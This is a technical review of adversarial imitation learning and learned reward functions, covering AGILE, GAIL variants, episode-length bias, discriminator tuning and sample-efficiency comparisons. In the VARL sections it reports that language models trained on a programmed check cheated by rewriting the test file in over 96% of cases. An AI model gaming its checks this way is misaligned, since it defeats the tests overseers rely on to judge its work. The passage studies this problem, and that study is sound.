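| AGILE: 1 if D > 0.5, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 | negative, no lower limit |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | positive, no upper limit |
| log-odds, log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no limit either way |
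| FAIRL, −h·e^h | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | −455 | at most 0.37, no lower limit |

The choice of reward function affects which improvements the agent is rewarded for most. Suppose the discriminator D scores a failed attempt 0.1, an ordinary success 0.9, and a success that closely resembles an expert's 0.999. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, moving from failure to ordinary success adds 2.2, and moving from there to the expert-like success adds another 4.6. With D itself the two gains are 0.8 and 0.1, and with AGILE's threshold they are 1 and 0. D or the threshold is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the instruction carried out. Unbounded rewards such as −log(1 − D) also make policy updates noisier, because a few extreme scores can dominate a batch.

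A hard threshold suppresses noise in scores far from the cutoff and amplifies it in scores close to it. If a state's score averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, AGILE's reward is almost always 1. If the average is 0.6 with the same standard deviation, the reward is 1 about 84% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.37, nearly four times the score's. The threshold also hides progress below it, since raising a score from 0.1 to 0.49 leaves the reward at 0. The agent therefore has to cross the threshold by luck or through the discriminator's early mistakes.

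Bahdanau and colleagues chose the threshold because it treats all non-goal states as equally undesirable. They also tried other thresholds and D itself as the reward, with similar but slightly worse results, so AGILE doesn't seem to depend on a hard threshold.

Bahdanau and colleagues originally described GAIL's reward as log D, which falls without limit as the discriminator becomes confident that a state is not a goal, and reported that dropping the logarithm was crucial. A later appendix corrects this description. In GAIL, the discriminator gives the agent high scores and the policy minimizes log D. With the labels reversed, as in AGILE, this becomes the reward −log(1 − D), which approaches 0 for clear failures. Bahdanau and colleagues expect that reward would work with AGILE but never tried it, so their experiments are evidence against log D and don't show that AGILE's rule is better than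 GAIL's.

The risk with −log(1 − D) comes from scores near 1. AGILE gives a reward at every step, so an agent that found a failure state mistakenly scored at 0.999 would receive three times as much reward per step as in a real goal state scored at 0.9.

### Sign and episode length

If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, an always-positive reward encourages it to prolong the episode and an always-negative one to end it early. Suppose the discriminator scores every step 0.5 and the agent can end the episode after 5 steps or 50. With −log(1 − D), the short episode earns 3.5 in total and the long one 35. With log D, they earn −3.5 and −35. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the incentive to prolong episodes survival bias and the incentive to end them early termination bias. Neither can arise in GridLU-Relations,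 where every episode lasts 30 steps.

The paper recommends rewards that can take either sign, such as the log-odds, but such a reward may still be negative most of the time. When the discriminator scores nearly everything at 0.1, the log-odds are −2.2 per step and the agent gains by ending the episode early. This probably happened in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where the log-odds did slightly better than GAIL's reward on Brax, a set of simulated bodies, but poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The researchers think the mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end their episodes early.

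The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other functions. The researchers then added an *absorbing state*, a technique from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* in which an episode moves into an extra, repeating state instead of ending. The discriminator learns to score this state like any other. If the agent falls sooner than the expert, the state is more common in the agent's data and gets a low reward. This change removed the advantage of −log(1 − D), which suggests that the agents had been learning largely from the sign of the reward and much less from the demonstrations.

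With the absorbing state in place, the best reward function depended on the source of the demonstrations. With demonstrations from a trained agent, the log-odds did best in every environment, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best.

Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what each reward makes the policy minimize when the discriminator is ideal. With the log-odds reward, the policy minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's behaviour from the expert's, which is infinite if the agent ever does something the expert never does. With GAIL's reward, it minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite. The agent's episodes had a fixed length and the human demonstrations didn't, so the agent may have been unable to match them exactly, and a finite divergence would penalize this mismatch less. The explanation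 is plausible, but it rests on only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

FAIRL did much worse than the other reward functions, mainly with algorithms that learn from a replay buffer. Limiting the size of its rewards helped significantly, which suggests that the exponential in its formula was the cause. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* also found that FAIRL performed poorly on both sets of tasks in that paper.

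### VARL's argument for using the score itself

VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, uses D itself, multiplied by the result of an automatic check. The log-odds wouldn't work in its place. A correct answer with a score of 0.1 would earn −2.2, while a wrong answer earns 0, so the model would do better by failing. More generally, if a function g(D) takes the place of D, the expected reward is

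pass rate × average of g(D) over the passing answers

If the average is negative, raising the pass rate lowers the reward. With an ideal discriminator, the average log-odds can never be positive. The functions −log(1 − D) and √(D/(1 − D)) are always positive but have no upper limit. D is positive and bounded, and with an ideal discriminator its average is

Σ ea/(e + a) = 1/2 − (1/4) Σ (e − a)²/(e + a)

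where e and a are the shares of each kind of answer among the examples and among the model's passing answers. The average reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the two distributions match, so using D still encourages imitation.

This argument is theoretical, since every VARL experiment used D. The researchers did test replacing the product with a sum. This made little difference when the model repaired programs, but it changed performance substantially on the arithmetic task, where the model could cheat by rewriting the test. A cheating answer that passes and gets a discriminator score of 0.05 earns 0.05 from the product but 1.05 from the sum, so only the product discourages cheating.

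### Paying at the end of an episode

VARL gives one reward per answer, so a positive reward doesn't encourage the model to write longer answers just to collect more rewards. Żołna and colleagues likewise reward their BabyAI agent only when it ends the episode with the "done" action, so two attempts with the same score earn the same reward, whether they take 5 steps or 50. A small constant inside the logarithm caps the reward.

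The sign of the final reward still matters because an agent that never chooses "done" receives zero reward. If the final reward were log D, every finished episode would receive a negative reward, and the agent would do best by letting the time run out. With −log(1 − D), the final reward is never negative, so finishing is never worse than running out of time.

Without the "done" action, success fell sharply, to 15.9% on PutNextLocal, perhaps partly because the agent got less practice. Żołna and colleagues point out that letting the agent stop speeds up training, because the same number of steps yields more episodes. If a task takes 5 steps and the limit is 50, for example, an agent that can't stop completes only a tenth as many episodes, and training ended after 48 hours at most. The reward may also have become less accurate. The demonstrations stop when the task is complete, so a discriminator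 trained on them may incorrectly score an episode in which the agent succeeds and then wanders until the time limit. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

This design relies on the policy to recognize when it has finished, whereas actor early stopping relies on the discriminator.

### Warm-up, update ratios and learning rates

VARL trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps, which should protect its pretrained language model from the early damage an untrained discriminator can do.

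The discriminator has to keep up with the policy without becoming so accurate that its reward becomes nearly constant. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses several discriminator updates per policy update so that the reward can track the changing policy. It also clips each reward to a fixed range, which limits the damage from extreme scores. Orsini and colleagues normally gave both networks the same number of training batches, but giving the discriminator twice as many helped slightly on tasks with a simulated hand.

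In the same study, the discriminators that needed a very low learning rate did best at 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. Rates below this brought no further improvement. The discriminators and the policy both used the Adam optimizer, which typically changes each weight by about the learning rate per update, so 10,000 discriminator updates at 0.000001 would change a weight by about 0.01 at most.

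This result applied only to discriminators with no regularizer, with positive-unlabeled learning, or with an entropy bonus that discourages extreme scores. The last two change the loss but don't constrain the network itself. The learning rate mattered much less with spectral normalization, gradient penalties, dropout or weight decay. Someone who already uses one of these four has little reason to slow the discriminator so drastically.

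AGILE appears to do the opposite, with a learning rate of 0.0005 for the discriminator and 0.0003 for the policy, but these rates are a poor guide to the actual pace. AGILE's optimizer, RMSProp, divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, which is 0.1 for the policy and practically zero for the discriminator. If gradients are typically about 0.01, the discriminator's steps are at least 18 times as large as the policy's. However, 15 workers train the policy and one trains the discriminator, so the policy gets roughly 15 updates for each discriminator update. Copying only the learning rates from AGILE could therefore produce a very different balance.

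### Accuracy cutoffs

VARL also adjusts the pace automatically, updating the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. Above that level, the discriminator stays fixed until the model's answers improve enough that it misclassifies them more often.

The same rule could work badly for an instruction-following agent, because the discriminator's accuracy also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose half of the discriminator's input episodes come from the expert, and a share p of the agent's episodes are successes that look like the expert's. An ideal discriminator scores these successes at 1/(1 + p), which is above 0.5, so it misclassifies them as the expert's, and its overall accuracy is 1 − p/2. An 80% cutoff would then block updates while fewer than 40% of the agent's episodes succeed and allow them later, when more of the negatives are mislabelled successes.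 VARL doesn't have this problem because its discriminator compares only correct answers with the examples, so its accuracy mainly reflects style.

The cutoff can also fail when accuracy is averaged over instructions, because a discriminator that is saturated on some instructions and at chance on others may stay below 80% overall and keep training on both.

### Stable training with poor play

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. It froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples exceeded 75%. Training was stable over about 5 million steps, with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55% to 60%. These figures are close to the loss of log 2 (about 0.69) and accuracy of 50% that GAIL's theory predicts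 for an agent that matches the expert.

The agent nevertheless played poorly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board. When it played against itself, 20% of episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for a policy trained by behavioural cloning. It did outscore the cloned policy when the two played each other, with about 1.36 goals for each one it conceded.

The agent's movements were also clearly different from the expert's. The agent commanded the maximum speed of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, while the expert never commanded more than 0.2. A rule that attributes any command above 0.2 metres per second to the agent would classify almost every step correctly. The low accuracy therefore probably means that the discriminator had not learned an easy distinction, rather than that the agent had come to resemble the expert.

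The cutoff may have contributed to this. A discriminator that labels everything as the agent's classifies all of the agent's samples correctly, but only half of a balanced set. A cutoff based only on the agent's samples would freeze the discriminator in that useless state. Measuring accuracy on expert examples as well prevents this.

Sohm and colleagues then tested what the discriminator had learned. They took expert examples, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and scored them again. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that the expert stays close to the ball. But the logit ranged only from 0 to 0.09, which corresponds to scores of 0.50 to 0.52 and a GAIL reward of 0.69 to 0.74. They don't claim that this narrow range caused the poor play, because the difference in speed could also explain it. They also evaluated only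 one trained GAIL policy.

### Checking the reward

Loss and accuracy measure how well the discriminator predicts where an example came from. They look much the same when the agent has matched the expert as when the discriminator has learned almost nothing, so smooth training curves can't show that the reward is correct. Checking the reward requires held-out examples whose outcomes are known independently, such as labelled successes and near misses for each instruction. The successes should score higher than the near misses, by enough to affect the policy's training. Varying one relevant feature at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did, can reveal which differences affect the reward.

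*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests for biases in episode length. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so a good agent keeps going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so a good agent ends the episode at once. A method that does well on one and badly on the other probably favours long or short episodes regardless of the task.

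Another check is to freeze the discriminator and train a policy against it under new conditions. Bahdanau and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their policy after changing how their grid world responded to the agent's actions. The policy recovered some of its original ability, which suggests that the reward reflected the goals and not just the differences between the expert and the latest policy.

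People can also judge the results directly. For GridLU-Arrangements, which has no programmed reward, Bahdanau and colleagues trained several agents and selected the one that best fooled its discriminator. They inspected the final states of 200 episodes and found the correct arrangement in only 58%. The success rate was 92% in episodes with four blocks and 24% in those with eight.

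## Sample efficiency compared with programmed rewards

A learned reward removes the need to write a success check, but someone has to supply examples, and the agent may need more practice. AGILE's experiments on GridLU-Relations give the most direct comparison of how much practice each kind of reward requires, because that task also has a programmed reward.

### AGILE and A3C on the same task

Bahdanau and colleagues trained all their policies with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which several workers act in parallel copies of the environment and update a shared policy. Some agents received AGILE's learned reward, and others received the programmed reward, which is 1 in a goal state and 0 everywhere else. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

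Agents trained with the learned reward learned faster than those trained with the programmed reward and reached 99.5% success. This is surprising because the learned reward is often wrong, especially early in training, while the programmed reward is always correct.

But AGILE had no such advantage over a stronger baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the agents with the programmed reward an auxiliary task called *reward prediction*, in which the agent replays the states that came just before a reward and predicts whether the reward was positive or zero. This trains the policy's network to recognize goal states even while the agent seldom reaches them. With this addition, A3C reached 99.9% and learned about as fast as AGILE. With the policy that reads the instruction as a plain sequence of words, AGILE reached 97.5% and trained almost as fast as A3C with reward prediction.

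The agent needed little or no extra practice with the learned reward on this task, but the experiment doesn't show that learned rewards reduce practice in general. The plain A3C agents used the settings of the AGILE policy, so they might have done better with settings tuned for them. A designer who can program a check for success can often also program partial rewards, such as one for picking up the right block, but Bahdanau and colleagues didn't test any. They also don't report a run that combines AGILE with reward prediction.

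### Do early mistakes act as a curriculum?

Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that AGILE beat plain A3C because its discriminator at first also rewards states that only partly satisfy the instruction. During the first 20 million steps, its rate of undeserved rewards was 20% to 50%. An agent told to put a red circle above a blue square might at first earn a reward for bringing the two close together, and later only for the exact arrangement. The task would then get harder as the discriminator improved, which would give the agent a curriculum.

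The faster learning almost certainly came from the undeserved rewards. The policies had the same network, algorithm and settings, and they shared no weights with the discriminator, so only the reward differed. The learned reward also withheld some earned rewards, but less than 3% of them, and withholding rewards is unlikely to help. The success of reward prediction suggests that plain A3C was slow because it rarely received a reward.

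The undeserved rewards may have helped only because they were frequent, not because they worked as a curriculum. A3C also gives the policy a bonus for varied actions, and when rewards are rare, this bonus dominates the updates. More frequent rewards of almost any kind would change that balance, and so would a smaller bonus. Alternatively, the discriminator may have encouraged exploration. When the agent visits a state often, that state enters the buffer as a negative and loses its reward, so the agent has to try something else.

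AGILE's results also fit the curriculum hypothesis poorly. When Bahdanau and colleagues raised ρ, the share of buffered states kept as negatives, the discriminator became accurate sooner. Nearly all of its errors were undeserved rewards, so it gave fewer of them as its accuracy improved. If those rewards were speeding up learning, the agents should have learned more slowly at first, but they learned faster. The hypothesis could still hold if a moderate number of undeserved rewards helps and a larger number does harm, but that version predicts much less.

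The missing control is a run that adds early undeserved rewards to the programmed reward, at the rate at which AGILE's discriminator gave them. One version would give these rewards in random states, and another in the states that the discriminator mistook for goals. If both versions helped equally, the frequency of the rewards would explain the benefit. If only the second helped, the benefit would depend on the rewarded states resembling goals, as the curriculum hypothesis assumes.

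### The price in examples

Unlike the programmed reward, AGILE needs many examples of goal states. With 8,000 of them, or about 8 per instruction, the agent succeeded more than half the time (Bahdanau and colleagues give 60% in their main text and "more than 50%" in an appendix). The best results required about 130,000, or 131 per instruction. These success rates are the highest reached at any point in training, so they don't reflect any later decline. Someone without a programmed reward would also have trouble telling when the agent had reached its peak.

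Memorization probably explains why small sets do so much worse. If all 16 workers act at the same speed, the discriminator makes about 2 million updates during training, each using 128 positive examples. That means training on each example about 2,000 times in a set of 130,000, and more than 30,000 times in a set of 8,000.

A generator produced these goal states with almost no human effort. If a person needed ten seconds to arrange and label each one, 130,000 would take about 360 hours, far longer than programming a check for five spatial relations. Learning the reward makes sense when such a check is much harder to write or when labelled examples already exist.

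### Arrangements without a programmed reward

GridLU-Arrangements is closer to the situation AGILE was designed for. Each of its 36 instructions names one of nine arrangements, such as a circle or a snake, and either one of three colours or no colour. The discriminator trained on 100,000 examples, about 0.03% of the possible goal states. The grid always contained four blocks of one colour, and in half of the episodes it also contained four blocks of a second colour, which the agent had to ignore.

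Bahdanau and colleagues trained for 100 million steps with ten random seeds. The selected policy succeeded 58% of the time overall, with 92% success with four blocks and 24% with eight. With eight blocks, the agent usually worked towards the right shape, but the other blocks got in its way and it couldn't recover.

This description suggests that the failures were due more to the policy than to the reward. An agent carrying a block can't enter an occupied cell, and eight blocks fill almost a third of the grid. But no agent trained on this task with a programmed reward, so we don't know whether one would have done better than 24%. Selecting the policy that best fooled its discriminator could also have favoured one that exploited the discriminator's mistakes. Testing the discriminator on hand-made eight-block grids, some correct and some nearly correct, would have shown how reliable it was.

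### A second test in simulated houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu et al., 2019) tested AGILE on a harder problem. The agent moves through simulated houses and follows instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the pan to the living room". It sees a low-resolution panorama in which each pixel is labeled with the object it shows. The training set has 1,004 tasks with ten demonstrations each, and the agent has 30 steps to finish a task.

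Language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL) avoids trial and error while it learns the reward. For each task, a solver with a full map of the house computes the best policy for the current reward. Training then raises the reward where the experts go more often than this policy and lowers it where they go less often. The learned reward needs only the agent's observation, its action and the instruction, so it can also be used in a house without a map.

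The experiments compared LC-RL with AGILE, a version of GAIL that used the same exact solver, and behavioural cloning. They also included a network trained to predict the programmed reward directly, as an upper limit on what a learned reward could achieve. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
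| Behavioural cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL, exact solver | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Predicting the programmed reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

Learning from demonstrations instead of from the programmed reward's values lowers performance by 19 percentage points on the training tasks and 29 in new houses. A common error was rewarding the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Even the network that learned from the programmed reward falls 14 points short of perfect on the training tasks, partly because some instructions are ambiguous (for example, a house may have two beds).

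AGILE solved 41% of the navigation tasks and none of the tasks that involved moving an object, so its overall score was 18%, far below its 99.5% on GridLU-Relations. Fu and colleagues trained its policy with DQN, an algorithm that learns from sampled experience, and they attribute the low score to the lack of an exact solver. This is plausible because, when they used DQN with the reward from the network trained on the programmed reward, the agent solved only 7.5% of the training tasks. Random exploration almost never reached the goal. AGILE's low score therefore doesn't show that a programmed reward would have worked better with the same algorithm. Fu and colleagues report no DQN run on the programmed reward, and they don't compare how many steps the methods needed.

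They then gave DQN an extra reward, computed from the map, for moving to more promising states. Success on the training tasks rose from 7.5% to 54.7% with the reward predicted from programmed values, but only from 8.0% to 12.9% with LC-RL's reward. They attribute this to the many small errors in rewards learned from demonstrations. An exact solver finds the large reward at the goal despite these errors, but an agent that learns by trial and error may follow the errors instead and never reach the goal.

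Undeserved rewards seem to hold the agent back here, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues propose that they help. The difference may depend on whether the reward keeps changing. LC-RL's reward was frozen when DQN trained on it, so the agent could get stuck at a spurious peak in the reward. AGILE's discriminator keeps training on the agent's states and can remove such a peak. Early mistakes might therefore help only if the discriminator corrects them soon enough.

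### Demonstrations and practice in BabyAI

Żołna and colleagues measured the number of demonstrations instead of the amount of practice. Their best method trains the discriminator on the agent's episodes with changed instructions and adds the Done Detector. With an eighth of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needed, it reached 99.7% on GoToLocal, 99.2% on PickupLoc and 99.6% on PutNextLocal. With a sixty-fourth, it fell just short of the required 99% on all three levels. The method therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of at least 8 but less than 64.

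The table compares results from two studies. The figures for BabyAI's programmed reward come from Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, who had published them for the same levels two years earlier. No new agent was trained on that reward for the comparison. All the numbers are for reaching 99% success.

| Level | Programmed reward, episodes | Cloning, demonstrations (Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues) | Cloning, demonstrations (Żołna and colleagues) | Adversarial, demonstrations |
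|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 903,000–1,114,000 | 148,500–193,200 | 125,000 | about 15,600 |
| PickupLoc | 1,447,000–1,643,000 | 204,300–241,200 | 354,000 | about 44,000 |
| PutNextLocal | 2,186,000–2,727,000 | 244,600–322,700 | 250,000 | about 31,000 |

Żołna and colleagues reused the earlier agent's network and training settings, but they don't report how many episodes their agents trained for. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether the learned reward required more practice or less. They evaluated each agent after every 100 updates, so they could have reported a count.

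The conditions also differed in ways that favour the programmed reward. BabyAI's checker ended an episode as soon as the agent succeeded, whereas the adversarial agent had to learn when to choose "done". The programmed reward was also larger for quicker solutions, falling from nearly 1 for immediate success to 0.1 for success at the last permitted step. The reference figures are also out of date, because Hui and colleagues later used a better network to cut the number of episodes by up to a factor of three. A fair test would train that network with each reward and count the episodes and demonstrations used.

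The figures are more useful for comparing human effort. On GoToLocal, an agent with the programmed reward needs roughly 60 to 70 verdicts of success or failure for every demonstration the adversarial agent needs. A program gives those verdicts automatically. If a person had to give them, providing demonstrations would be much less work, because a typical one on this level has only five steps.

The factor of 8 also depends on the cloning baseline. On PickupLoc, Żołna and colleagues' estimate for cloning is about 50% higher than the top of the earlier range. Compared with that range, their method needs about a fifth as many demonstrations. Better forms of cloning narrow the gap further. When the bot demonstrated the tasks the agent had just failed, cloning needed only 93,000 to 107,000 demonstrations on GoToLocal. An agent that had already trained on GoToLocal needed 71,200 to 88,900 on PickupLoc,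 about twice what the adversarial method used, although this figure seems to leave out the GoToLocal demonstrations.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that sample efficiency would have to improve at least a thousandfold before real people could teach the agents. For behavioral cloning on GoToLocal, that would mean learning from 150 to 190 demonstrations. The adversarial method came close to 99% success with about 2,000.

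### A discriminator without a verifier

In AGILE's grids, success is visible in the final image. Success is harder for a discriminator to judge when it depends on something the discriminator's input doesn't show directly. *Right in the Right Way* tests this with language models by removing VARL's automatic check and training on the discriminator's score alone.

For the bug-fixing task, the researchers used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. A corrected program counted as right if it passed all its tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on this check alone. Training on the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy, though the model learned to make small edits like those of human programmers. The researchers explain that the examples plainly show how large an edit should be but only implicitly show what makes it correct. A single wrong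 character can make a program fail, and a discriminator can reject most of the model's answers without learning to detect such errors.

The result was similar on the arithmetic task, where VARL raised accuracy from 20% to 60% and the discriminator alone brought no meaningful improvement. Models trained only on the programmed check cheated by rewriting the test file in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A programmed reward is therefore a reliable standard of comparison only if the agent can't exploit it.

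Cai and colleagues had more success without a verifier on mathematics problems. Their critic compared answers with an expert's and reasoned before deciding, whereas VARL's discriminator scores one answer at a time. These differences may explain why the critic judged correctness better, but the tasks and models also differ.

### Reward models trained in advance

Several recent reward models learn from recordings before policy training begins, and researchers have compared some of them with programmed or human-provided rewards.

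*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate from a video and an instruction how much of the task the robot has completed. The target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration and is 0 when the instruction doesn't match the video. To imitate failures, *ReWiND* plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that a robot that lifted a cup appears to put it down again, and trains the network to lower its estimate.

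Robots practiced with this reward on eight simulated manipulation tasks that were not in the training data, with three seeds per task. After 100,000 steps, they succeeded 79% of the time (an average that excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results). Robots rewarded only for success stayed near zero, and those using another learned reward, Video-Language Critic, reached about 40%.

ReWiND still uses a success signal alongside its learned reward. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus of 200 when the robot succeeds, and in the real-robot experiments a person decides when it has succeeded. The bonus is probably essential. An episode ends on success, and the progress estimate gives up to 1 per step for up to 128 steps, so without the bonus a robot could earn more by stopping just short of the goal. The experiment therefore shows that learned progress estimates make a success signal much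 more useful, but it doesn't compare them with a programmed reward for partial progress.

AGILE's 500 million steps are 5,000 times ReWiND's 100,000, but they were spread over 990 instructions, or about 505,000 steps each. ReWiND's policy had also already trained on 20 related tasks, and its reward model had learned from about 356,000 recordings of other robots. The ReWiND researchers chose test tasks on which the initial policy behaved reasonably. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that backwards video can be physically implausible and may not resemble the way robots really make mistakes and recover.

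Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, do include a programmed reward for partial progress. Their model learns to rank pairs of camera images by how close each is to fulfilling the instruction. They use its score φ to add a *shaping* term to a programmed success signal:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action and γ is the discount per step. A robot that stands still at φ = 0.9 would earn 0.9 per step if φ itself were the reward. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term gives it −0.009, so it gains nothing by waiting near the goal. In theory, such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't strictly hold here, because camera images may not show the whole state.

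Krack and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight simulated tasks for up to a million steps each. The policies solved some tasks with only the success signal, but most required the programmed progress reward or the learned shaping term. They did not solve the assembly task with any reward. This is good evidence that a learned reward can provide much of the benefit of a detailed programmed one. However, Krack and colleagues trained their model on programmed rewards for these same tasks, so someone had already written the rewards it replaced.

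The wrong-drawer experiment by Luo, Xu and colleagues is a more realistic comparison, because their reward model had not learned from a programmed reward for the task. The learned reward initially raised success by less than half as much as the programmed reward did, but after they corrected it, the two gains were about equal.
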